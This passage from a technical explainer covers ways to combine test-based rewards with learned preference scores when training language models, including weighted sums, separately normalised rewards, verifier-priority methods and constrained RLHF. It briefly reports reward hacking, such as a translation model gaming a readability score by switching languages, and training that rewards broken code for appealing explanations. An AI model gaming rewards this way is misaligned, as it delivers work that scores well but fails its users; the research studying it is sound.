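| Answer | Passes tests | Preference score | Advantage at $\alpha = 0.2$ | Advantage at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | −0.47 | 0.33 |
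| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.16 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | −1.40 | −1.47 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, C's lead of 0.7 in preference outweighs the 0.25 that A gets for passing, so the update makes the broken repair more likely and the working one less likely. At $\alpha = 0.5$, both working repairs come out ahead. The order of A and C flips at a weight of about 0.41, a threshold specific to these four answers. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition: every passing answer beats every failing one only if $\alpha$ exceeds $(1-\alpha)$ times the range of the preference scores. For scores between 0 and 1, this means a weight above 0.5.

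Reward model scores often have no fixed range. If they span ten points, the required weight is about 0.91. Raising the weight also reduces the effect of preference among the answers that pass. B's advantage is 0.98 higher than A's at $\alpha = 0.5$ but only 0.13 higher at $\alpha = 0.9$, so training favours the clear explanation much less strongly.

#### Scale and spread

Adding a constant to every preference score changes nothing under GRPO, but multiplying the scores by a constant does, since it changes how many points of preference a passed test has to outweigh. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how spread determines influence. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, then in a large group the correlation between the first reward and GRPO's advantage is

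$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

Suppose half of the repairs pass, so the test reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reward model's raw scores have a standard deviation of 2. If a developer adds the two without weighting them, the advantage has a correlation of 0.24 with the test reward and 0.97 with the reward model's score, so the model is trained almost entirely on preference. The test reward's influence also depends on the prompt's difficulty. If only one repair in sixteen passes, its correlation with the advantage falls to about 0.12.

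A fixed weight also gives a preference point the same value for every output, which may not be justified. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that only the ranking of a reward model's scores is trustworthy, because a gap of 0.6 might reflect a real difference in quality for some outputs and mean nothing for others.

#### The same weight on different prompts

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes a weight harder to interpret. Suppose all four repairs of an easier function pass, with preference scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The test reward is the same for all four, so after the division the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 for any $\alpha$ below 1. A difference of 0.03 in preference, which could easily be noise, then produces an update about as large as the difference between working and broken code does on another prompt.

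*Plan-R1* (2025), which applies language-modelling methods to planning vehicle trajectories, describes dividing by $\sigma$ as a hidden weight of $1/\sigma$ on every group. This weight may be harmless when there is only one goal. But when the sizes of the rewards express priorities, such as safety being worth more than comfort, the weight can distort those priorities. A group whose members differ only in a minor reward has a small $\sigma$, so it gets a large weight.

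### Normalising each reward before adding

One response to unequal spread is to standardise each reward separately. Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, subtracts each reward's group mean and divides by its group standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Rescaling a reward model then no longer changes the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each also has the same correlation with the advantage.

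One test of this used translation into Chinese with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. One reward was a learned score for accuracy and the other a score for readability, which varied more. Under ordinary GRPO, the model raised its readability score by writing in languages other than Chinese. The share of such outputs rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7%, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. A penalty for outputs in the wrong language fixed most of the problem without normalising the rewards separately. With the penalty, GRPO's share fell to 1.2%, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. The faulty readability score did more harm here than the difference in how much the two rewards varied.

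In a second test, closer to RLHF, Ichihara and colleagues combined a preference reward model with a rule that rewarded replies close to a reference length. The two conflicted because the reward model favoured long replies. With a Qwen model, GRPO raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 while the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, hardly different from the untrained model. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both goals matter, but a developer who wanted better replies would see no gain in preference from the training. The researchers also acknowledge that giving rewards equal influence is wrong when one goal should come first or one reward model is less reliable.

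#### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a similar method and tested it on larger tasks. The method was motivated by the observation that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose an answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format, and GRPO samples two answers per prompt. If the totals are 0 and 1 on one prompt and 0 and 2 on another, GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1 on both prompts, even though the better answer met one goal on the first prompt and two on the second.

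Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, or GDPO, applies GRPO's advantage formula to each reward $k$ separately and then takes a weighted sum:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

Here $A_{k,i}$ is the advantage of output $i$ on reward $k$ alone, and $w_k$ is that reward's weight. With weights of 1, the totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −1 and 1, but the totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and 2. A last step normalises the advantages across all prompts in the batch so they don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

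GDPO does not restore every difference that GRPO loses. Suppose two of three answers are correct but badly formatted, and the third is wrong but well formatted. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO produces nonzero advantages in this case. However, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel and the advantages are still zero unless the rewards are weighted unequally.

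Adding rewards erases differences between answers mainly when the rewards have few possible values. Preference scores vary continuously, so totals rarely coincide, and the four repairs of the median function all get different advantages under ordinary GRPO. For those repairs, GDPO with equal weights gives advantages of 0.15 for A, 1.85 for B, 0.13 for C and −2.13 for D before the batch step. The working repair A leads the broken repair C by only about 0.02, whereas the plain sum at $\alpha = 0.5$ separated them by 0.49. If A's preference score were 0.1 instead of 0.2, C would have the higher advantage. Pronesti and colleagues note that GDPO does not guarantee that passing answers beat failing ones.

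Separate normalisation also amplifies small differences in preference scores. If the four scores were 0.47, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.46, GDPO would give the same advantages as before, because it rescales every spread to the same size. The plain sum at $\alpha = 0.5$ would put A at 0.94 and C at −0.92. When a reward model scores the answers almost equally, the test results largely determine the advantages under the plain sum, while GDPO gives the preference scores as much influence as if they differed widely. One alternative is to estimate each reward's mean and spread once, on a separate dataset, and keep them fixed. Ichihara and colleagues found that this also prevented reward hacking in their translation task, though the estimates varied between datasets.

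#### What GDPO improved

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, between −3 and 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and the other was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 otherwise. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's gains over GRPO were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, as Dr. GRPO does, did not produce these gains. Accuracy was 29.3%, and no outputs had the correct format.

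In mathematics, the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult math competition.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
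| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but every model was at least slightly less accurate than before training. On easier tests the results were closer, and GRPO was sometimes a little more accurate.

Changing the weights did little to protect accuracy. Staying within the length limit was easier than solving the math problems, and the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dipped. In the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the limit. The share on AIME clearly rose only at 0.25. It worked better to give short answers the length reward only if they were also correct. GDPO's accuracy on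 AIME then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on programming problems. With one reward for passing tests and another for length, GDPO passed an average of 65.8% of tests on CodeContests, compared with 63.2% for GRPO, and 48.4% on another set, compared with 45.1%. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its responses were too long.

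Liu and colleagues present these rewards as stand-ins for human preferences, but they all come from rules or program runs, not from scores learned from people's judgments. The experiments are good evidence for normalising different kinds of reward separately, but they don't test a noisy preference score as one of the rewards. GDPO is easy to adopt because the training library TRL offers it as a setting. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO by adjusting each reward's influence according to how close the model is to mastering that reward. Without this adjustment, the method is the same as GDPO.

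### Adding preference scores to checked answers

In 2024, while developing its open Tülu 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI tested adding a reward model's score to a reward for correct answers. The researchers took a model that had already been through preference training and used PPO to train it on the school word problems in GSM8K. A correct final answer earned 10 points and a wrong one 0. In a second set of runs, they added the reward model's score to these points. They tried both versions at six strengths of the KL penalty.

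Training on correctness alone gave better results on GSM8K. With the reward model's scores added, the average over a broader set of benchmarks was also noisier. The researchers therefore trained the final models on verifiable rewards alone at this stage.

Unsurprisingly, a preference score adds little on GSM8K, where comparing one number with the reference shows whether an answer is right. At best the score makes a solution read better, but it can also reward a wrong solution for being well written. The researchers did not report trying different weights, so the scores may have had too much influence. They also did not report separately whether people preferred the resulting solutions. The result is a reason not to add a preference score by default when a program can check the whole task. It is much weaker evidence about tasks such as the median repair, where the user also has to read the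 explanation.

### Sums that choose preference pairs

A sum can also select training data for DPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program adds up each answer's rewards, and the answers with the highest and lowest totals become the chosen and rejected responses. The weight matters less here than in GRPO. Among the four repairs of the median function, B has the highest total and D the lowest at any weight between about 0.09 and 1. Even $\alpha = 0.2$, which led GRPO to reinforce a broken repair, would give DPO a sensible pair. However, DPO learns nothing from A and C, the two answers on which the rewards disagree most.

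Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built such a system from a preference reward model called ArmoRM and two checks. For factual accuracy, a language model identified where two answers disagreed and judged which claims were right, using either its own knowledge or a search engine. For instructions such as a word limit, a language model wrote a short Python program to test each requirement, and the score was the share of requirements met. Another language model decided which checks a prompt needed. The final reward was

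$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is ArmoRM's score, $A_x$ is the set of checks selected for prompt $x$, and $a_i$ is the result of check $i$. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1. As with GRPO, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, which depends on how much ArmoRM's scores vary within a set of answers.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with DPO. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions, and they selected a preference pair from each set of eight using either the ArmoRM score alone or the full sum.

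| Benchmark | Before DPO | ArmoRM alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Training on pairs chosen by the preference model alone made the language model worse at factual questions, and using the summed reward reversed that loss. The extra checks hardly changed the score on MT-Bench, which uses a language model to judge conversations and is the closest of these measures to general preference. The advantage was less consistent when Peng and colleagues chose pairs from other models' existing answers. The summed reward still did better on TriviaQA, at 55.1 against 52.5, but slightly worse on TruthfulQA, CELLO and MT-Bench.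 The checks may help most when they catch the trained model's own mistakes. Not all of them are environment rewards in the strict sense, because the factual check is a language model's judgment.

In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) chose between explanations of exam questions by adding two scores with equal weight. One score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the explanation implied the correct answer, and the other was a language model's rating of the explanation. Neither came from human comparisons. A sum can select an explanation that does worse on one of the scores, so they also tried a version that multiplied the two and discarded explanations that didn't cover the answer. On average, the two versions' classifier scores were within about one percentage point of each other.

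Training on the combined score raised the classifier's score in 11 of 15 cases, across three models and five subjects. The results for Qwen3-8B on a biology course show why the comparison should include the starting model. Both versions of the combined score beat training on the classifier alone (0.142) and on the rating alone (0.137). But the model that Bao and colleagues report for that course scored 0.182, down from 0.196 before any preference training.

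## Giving one reward priority over the other

A weighted sum of the two rewards lets a good enough explanation make up for broken code. Someone who needs a working median function would probably reject that trade at any weight, since a function that returns the wrong median is useless however well the assistant explains it. Developers can give test results priority in several ways. They can limit the preference score to a range so narrow that it never outweighs a test result. They can rank answers by test result and use preference only to break ties. Or they can set a minimum pass rate and maximise the preference score subject to it.

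The table applies the band and the ranking to the four repairs from the weighted-sum example. A works but is terse, B works and has a clear explanation, C is broken but charming, and D is broken and terse. The last column gives the weighted sum with a weight of 0.8 on the tests.

| Answer | Passes tests | Preference score | Reward with bands | Advantage with bands | Advantage from ranking | Advantage from plain sum |
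|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.79 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −1.09 | −2.00 | −1.18 |

### Bands around pass and fail

The banded rewards follow HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues published in October 2025. HERO splits a prompt's answers into those that pass the verifier and those that fail, and rescales the learned scores within each part:

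$$\hat r_i = v_i - b + 2b\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, $s_i$ is the learned score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among answers with the same pass/fail result. The half-width $b$ was 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 otherwise. With $b = 0.05$, passing answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05 and failing ones between −0.05 and 0.05, so a failing answer always earns less than a passing one, whatever their learned scores. This holds for any $b$ below 0.5.

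The rescaling always stretches the scores to fill the band, so if A had scored 0.79 instead of 0.2, B would still get 1.05 and A 0.95. The narrow band keeps the noise this adds small as long as the group contains both passes and failures.

HERO also weights prompts differently by multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by a factor that grows with the spread of the learned scores, on the theory that the model can learn more from prompts where those scores vary more. The factor runs from 0.5 to 2 in the main description and from 0.4 to 3 in the appendix. Taken literally, the formula should have no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes any factor that all the rewards share. The factor can matter only if the implementation applies it to the advantages or skips the division. Tao and colleagues do report that it improved results from 60.8 to 62.0 on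 problems that are easy to check.

#### What HERO improved

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, after briefly fine-tuning it on its own correct answers. Each run used 2,000 mathematics problems and eight sampled answers per problem. They compared HERO with training on the verifier alone and on the learned score alone, then repeated the comparison on OctoThinker-8B, a larger but weaker model. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with checkable answers and two with hard-to-check answers, which a GPT-4 model graded against reference answers.

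| Model and training problems | Checkable: verifier | Checkable: learned score | Checkable: HERO | Hard to check: verifier | Hard to check: learned score | Hard to check: HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |
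| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 37.6 | 38.1 | 40.1 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.0 | 27.8 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.4 | 35.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 33.2 |

HERO has the best average in every row, but not the best score on every benchmark. When OctoThinker was trained on easy-to-check problems, HERO scored 28.4 on HardVerify-Math, below both the verifier (31.6) and the learned score (29.6). Its higher average came entirely from the other hard-to-check benchmark. HardVerify-Math has 250 problems and each model answered once, so HERO trailed the verifier by eight answers. Qwen's gain of 12.2 points on the same benchmark is about 30 answers, which is harder to attribute to chance.

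The choice of training problems mattered about as much as the reward. Qwen scored slightly higher on the hard-to-check tests when trained on easy-to-check problems with the verifier alone (57.1) than when trained on hard-to-check problems with HERO (56.5). Tao and colleagues built the hard-to-check set from problems where generated answers failed the verifier, so it probably also contains problems that were simply difficult to solve.

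A better verifier could also have produced part of the gain. With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter language model as the verifier, Qwen scored 62.5 on the hard-to-check tests, about halfway between its scores with the rule-based verifier and with HERO.

Models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards did about as well as those trained on the verifier alone. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, they scored 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on the checkable tests, against 58.3 for the verifier alone. On HardVerify-Math they scored between 60.2 and 61.4, against 61.0 for the verifier alone and 73.2 for HERO. The sums may have been easy to beat because the learned scorer's values range over many points. If Tao and colleagues added those values unscaled, even a weight of 0.9 on the verifier would not have guaranteed that a correct answer got a higher reward than a wrong one.

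### Ranking by correctness first

A strict order removes the band's width as a setting. In G3PO, Pronesti and colleagues sort a prompt's answers by correctness, break ties by learned score, and compute the advantage from the rank alone:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

$\rho_i$ is the answer's rank, where 1 is the best, and $G$ is the number of answers. Answers that tie on both rewards share their average rank. With four untied answers, the advantages are always 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, however close the scores are. This is useful when the scorer's ranking is more reliable than its scores.

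They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problem set with eight answers per prompt, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.0 |
| Verifier alone, GRPO | 37.4 |
| Learned score alone, GRPO | 36.4 |
| Learned score alone, by rank | 37.1 |
| Weighted sum, 0.2 on the verifier | 36.0 |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on the verifier | 37.5 |
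| Weighted sum, 0.8 on the verifier | 39.5 |
| GDPO (each reward normalised separately) | 37.6 |
| G3PO | 42.1 |

G3PO beat the best weighted sum on all seven benchmarks, by 1.5 to 4.2 points and by 2.6 on average. These results come from a single training seed, so it is unclear how much of the lead another run would reproduce.

Pronesti and colleagues' own comparison casts doubt on their claim that the gain comes from the strict priority of the verifier. The reported averages of the learned score, from 0.64 to 0.91, suggest that it lies between 0 and 1. If so, the sum with a weight of 0.8 already had the same strict order as G3PO, as it does for the four repairs. The two methods differ in how far apart they place the answers. B leads A by 0.30 under the sum and by 1.33 under G3PO, so the learned score has much more influence under G3PO among answers with the same verdict. Ranking alone does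 not explain the gain either, since ranking on the verifier alone scored 36.0, less than ordinary GRPO. Ranking answers by the 0.8 sum would produce exactly G3PO's advantages, so the useful comparison is between different spacings of the same order.

The even spacing can also give advantages the wrong sign, though it doesn't when two of four answers work. Strict priority guarantees that working code gets a higher advantage than broken code, but not that the advantage of working code is positive. If seven of eight repairs pass, their advantages run from 2 down to −1.43, and the three working repairs with the lowest preference scores all get negative ones. If only one of the eight passes, it gets 2, but the three broken repairs with the highest preference scores get 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29, so training makes them more likely too. With $b = 0.05$ and eight answers, HERO's narrow bands avoid both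 problems by keeping every pass above the group's mean and every failure below it.

A priority order can have more than two levels. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) sorts answers by correctness, then by length in coarse ranges, then by a reward model's preference. It includes length because reward models tend to favour long answers. In the median example, though, sorting by length could put repair A's one-word explanation ahead of B's clear one. The preference score could change that only if both replies fell in the same length range.

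### A minimum pass rate

Bands and rankings compare answers to one prompt. A constraint applies to the policy as a whole. A developer might want the replies people like best, provided that at least 90% of repairs pass:

$$\max_\pi\; V_{\text{pref}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{env}}(\pi) \ge d$$

$V_{\text{pref}}$ and $V_{\text{env}}$ are the policy's average preference and test rewards, $d$ is the threshold, here 0.9, and the KL penalty can stay in the objective. The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint into a term with an adjustable weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

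$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\max_\pi\; V_{\text{pref}}(\pi) + \lambda\big(V_{\text{env}}(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - V_{\text{env}}(\pi))\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. While too few repairs pass, $\lambda$ grows. Once enough pass, it shrinks, and preference counts for more.

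For any fixed $\lambda$ this is a weighted sum, in which a passed test is worth $\lambda$ points of preference. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.25, the value at which the broken repair C beat the working repair A. If 60% of repairs pass, the target is 90%, and $\eta = 0.5$, each update adds 0.15. After four updates $\lambda$ is 0.85, which exceeds C's lead of 0.7 in preference, so A scores higher than C. The developer still has to choose a number, but a target pass rate is easier to reason about than the number of preference points a pass should be worth.

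This form of priority is weaker than in HERO or G3PO. A policy that meets the threshold may still answer one request in ten with broken code that scores well on preference, and it gets no extra reward for passing more often than required. Constraining the preference score instead is awkward because the score has no natural zero. Using a win rate against fixed reference replies, like StepFun's, would make the threshold interpretable.

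#### Finding a useful threshold

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints because a learned reward is a good guide only up to a point. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, one for overlap with the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent, such as asking or informing. When they maximised either reward alone, an independent evaluation score rose until a turning point, which they called a proxy point, and then fell. The proxy points shifted when they considered both rewards together, so they estimated the two points jointly.

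Their most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding each reward exactly at its proxy point. The reward multipliers could become negative, which pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. The method ended with a higher evaluation score than PPO on a fixed weighted sum, even though they had picked the best of ten settings for the sum, and it held up better when they trained three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

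Locating the proxy points required an evaluation that the researchers trusted more than the rewards. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety, so the experiment supports using constraints to prevent over-optimization but doesn't show that readers prefer the resulting text. Locating the points also took ten preliminary runs, though a later version of the method searched for them within a single run.

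The multipliers can adjust too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried the method with a language-model-based reward and found that multipliers stayed high long after the policy had met the constraint. It addressed this by replacing the smooth function that bounded the multipliers with a simple cutoff.

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the standard theoretical guarantee covers the average of the policies produced during training, not the final policy, which is the one a developer would deploy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that averaging the parameters of large models isn't possible, and replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the policy violates the constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the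 multipliers and changes the updates so that the guarantee covers the final policy.

#### Constraints with GRPO

GRPO complicates the method because it divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rescales the multipliers. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of constraint $k$ within a group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined reward, the constraint's effective multiplier is $\lambda_k \sigma_k / \sigma_S$. Raising one multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$, which changes the effective size of all the others.

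They saw the consequences in a driving task. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the model never reached the 99% target. The reward for progress along the route kept improving even though it had almost no weight. They solve this by normalising each reward separately, as GDPO and MO-GRPO do. With this change, the model improved at staying on the drivable area within about 1,000 steps.

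They also trained Qwen2.5 models on the school word problems in GSM8K. The objective was to write short answers while meeting minimum rates of correct answers, correct format and whole-number results. The table shows the share of test problems the models answered correctly.

| Model size | Required in training | GDPO | Constraints, rewards combined first | Constraints, rewards normalised first | Constraints with PPO |
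|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

The constraint's effect is clearest in the 7-billion-parameter model. Its answers averaged 127 tokens under GDPO and 257 under the constraint, while the share of wrong answers fell from nearly a quarter to about a ninth. GDPO might have come closer to this result with a higher weight on correctness, but the developer would have had to find that weight by trial and error.

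Every constrained model met its targets on the training problems but missed the correctness target on the test problems, so meeting a 95% constraint in training does not guarantee 95% in use. Girgis and colleagues also warn that a target the model cannot reach can halt progress on everything else, because the multiplier on that target keeps growing.

### When the verifier is wrong or gives no signal

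The benefit of giving a verifier priority depends on how accurate the verifier is. Suppose a faulty test rejects repair B, which works and has the clear explanation. G3PO then ranks the answers A, C, B, D, so the broken repair C gets an advantage of 0.67 and B gets −0.67. With HERO's bands, B gets −0.51. A plain sum with equal weights gives B 0.12, because its high preference score partly offsets the wrong verdict. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that in their method, verifier errors affect the advantage at full strength, while errors in the learned score can only reorder answers with the same verdict.

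Whether the sum protects against a verifier error depends on whether the verifier wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected an answer. If weak tests pass C, G3PO ranks it first, but so does the equal-weight sum, because C has the highest preference score. A preference score can correct a wrong verdict only when people prefer the right answer. Giving the verifier priority is therefore reasonable for mathematics checkers that rarely accept a wrong answer and don't reject too many correct ones. It is riskier for code with few tests.

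A checker that rejects correct answers can also make a constraint impossible to meet. On the HardVerify-Math problems, the best symbolic checker that Tao and colleagues tested recognised 68% of correct answers. A policy that answered every problem correctly would therefore score only 68% and could not meet a 90% threshold. The multiplier would rise without limit, leaving the preference reward with almost no influence.

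#### When every answer fails

If all four repairs fail, the verifier cannot separate them, and plain GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. G3PO ranks the repairs by learned score alone, which gives C an advantage of 2. HERO keeps the rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, but this narrow band does not limit the damage under standard GRPO, because dividing by the rewards' small standard deviation restores them to full size. C gets an advantage of 1.13, exactly what it would get from training on the preference score alone.

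Although the learned score has lower priority, it has the most influence on hard tasks, because groups in which every answer fails are most common there.

Some researchers favour giving one reward priority over the other. *VeriGate* (2026) uses GRPO on the verifier's results whenever answers differ in correctness, and turns to a learned scorer of individual reasoning steps only when every answer fails. A scorer that recognises a promising first step can guide a model toward its first success. HERO's results also suggest that grading failed answers is useful. A version that graded only the failing answers reached 61.4 on the checkable tests and 68.4 on hard-to-check ones, against 59.4 and 62.2 for a version that appears to have graded only the passing answers.

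The opposite rule makes more sense for a score that measures how much people like a reply. When every repair works, only preference is left to improve, so the developer can safely use the score to rank the replies. But when every repair fails, the score rewards the most appealing description of code that doesn't work. A developer could prevent this by setting the advantages for those prompts to zero.

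### What the learned scores measured

Whether these results carry over to human preference depends on what the scorers were trained on. HERO's scorer, AceMath-7B-RM, was trained on answers whose correctness a program could check, and its scores agree well with the verifier's labels. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, it scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time on average, and 92% of the time in the median group. HERO therefore combines a strict test of correctness with a softer estimate of correctness. The estimate can identify correct answers that the verifier missed, which a score for tact or clarity could not do.

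G3PO's mathematics scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its end. Pronesti and colleagues say such models are generally trained on human preference data, but they don't say how this one was trained. In their worked example, it gave higher scores to sound algebraic steps and lower scores to a poorly justified search through possible values. These scores assess the reasoning, and a person who enjoyed reading the solution might disagree with them.

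Pronesti and colleagues' medical experiments are a little closer to ordinary writing. The scorer judged reasoning steps against clinical guidelines. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice questions, and it averaged 65.2% on four medical benchmarks with G3PO and 62.7% with the verifier alone. They then gave the trained models 2,242 open-ended medical questions, and Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against lists of weighted criteria. G3PO scored 48.1%, the verifier alone 45.4% and the learned score alone 19.1%. The criteria describe what a good medical answer should contain, so the gain probably reflects better content. They did not test weighted sums on medical questions, so it's unclear whether strict priority caused the gain.

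Human judgments play a larger part in Safe RLHF, a constrained method that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) contrasts with standard, single-reward RLHF. People compare replies for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness labels and another learns a cost from the harmfulness labels. Training maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Both the reward and the cost come from people's judgments, and no program checks what the model did. An experiment on the median function would need the missing combination of tests with priority, a reward model trained on people's choices between working repairs, and new readers to judge whether the explanations improved.

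## Assigning reward to turns and tokens

A weighted sum or a banded reward still gives a whole attempt one number. Suppose the assistant repairs the median function in three turns. It first reads the file. It then makes a wrong edit that averages two neighbouring values whatever the length of the list, and a test report shows that the number of passing tests has fallen from four to two out of eight. In the third turn it corrects the edit, so all eight tests pass, and explains the bug to the user. The transcript may contain thousands of tokens, including some from the file and the test report. The credit assignment problem is how training should turn the final number into an update for every token the assistant wrote, including those in the wrong edit.

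### Leaving out the environment's text

The environment's part of a trajectory's probability doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the loss should cover only the tokens that the model wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_k m_k}\sum_k m_k \min\big(\rho_k A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_k\big)$$

The mask $m_k$ is 1 if the model wrote token $k$ and 0 if the environment did. The rest of the formula is PPO's clipped objective. Masked tokens stay in the context, so the assistant still reads the test report. Without the mask, a successful attempt would also train the assistant to write "8 passed" itself. *R1-Searcher* (2025) applies the same mask to the KL penalty when a model retrieves documents.

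In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters averaged 36.1 on seven sets of questions with the mask and 34.5 without it. *Search-R1* (2025) also reports steadier training and better results with the mask. *SSRL* (2025) found that masking helped even when the model wrote the "retrieved" text from its own memory. That text is the model's own action, so the argument from the trajectory's probability doesn't explain this benefit.

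### One advantage for every token

GRPO gives every unmasked token of an attempt the same advantage. Suppose the three-turn attempt ends like repair B in the earlier example, with all tests passing and a preference score of 0.8, and the other attempts in its group end like A, C and D. With equal weights on the two rewards, each unmasked token in the attempt gets an advantage of 1.31, including the tokens of the wrong edit. The preference score is combined with the test reward before the group comparison, so a reader's approval of the explanation also reinforces the wrong edit. GRPO adds the KL penalty separately, as a term in each token's loss.

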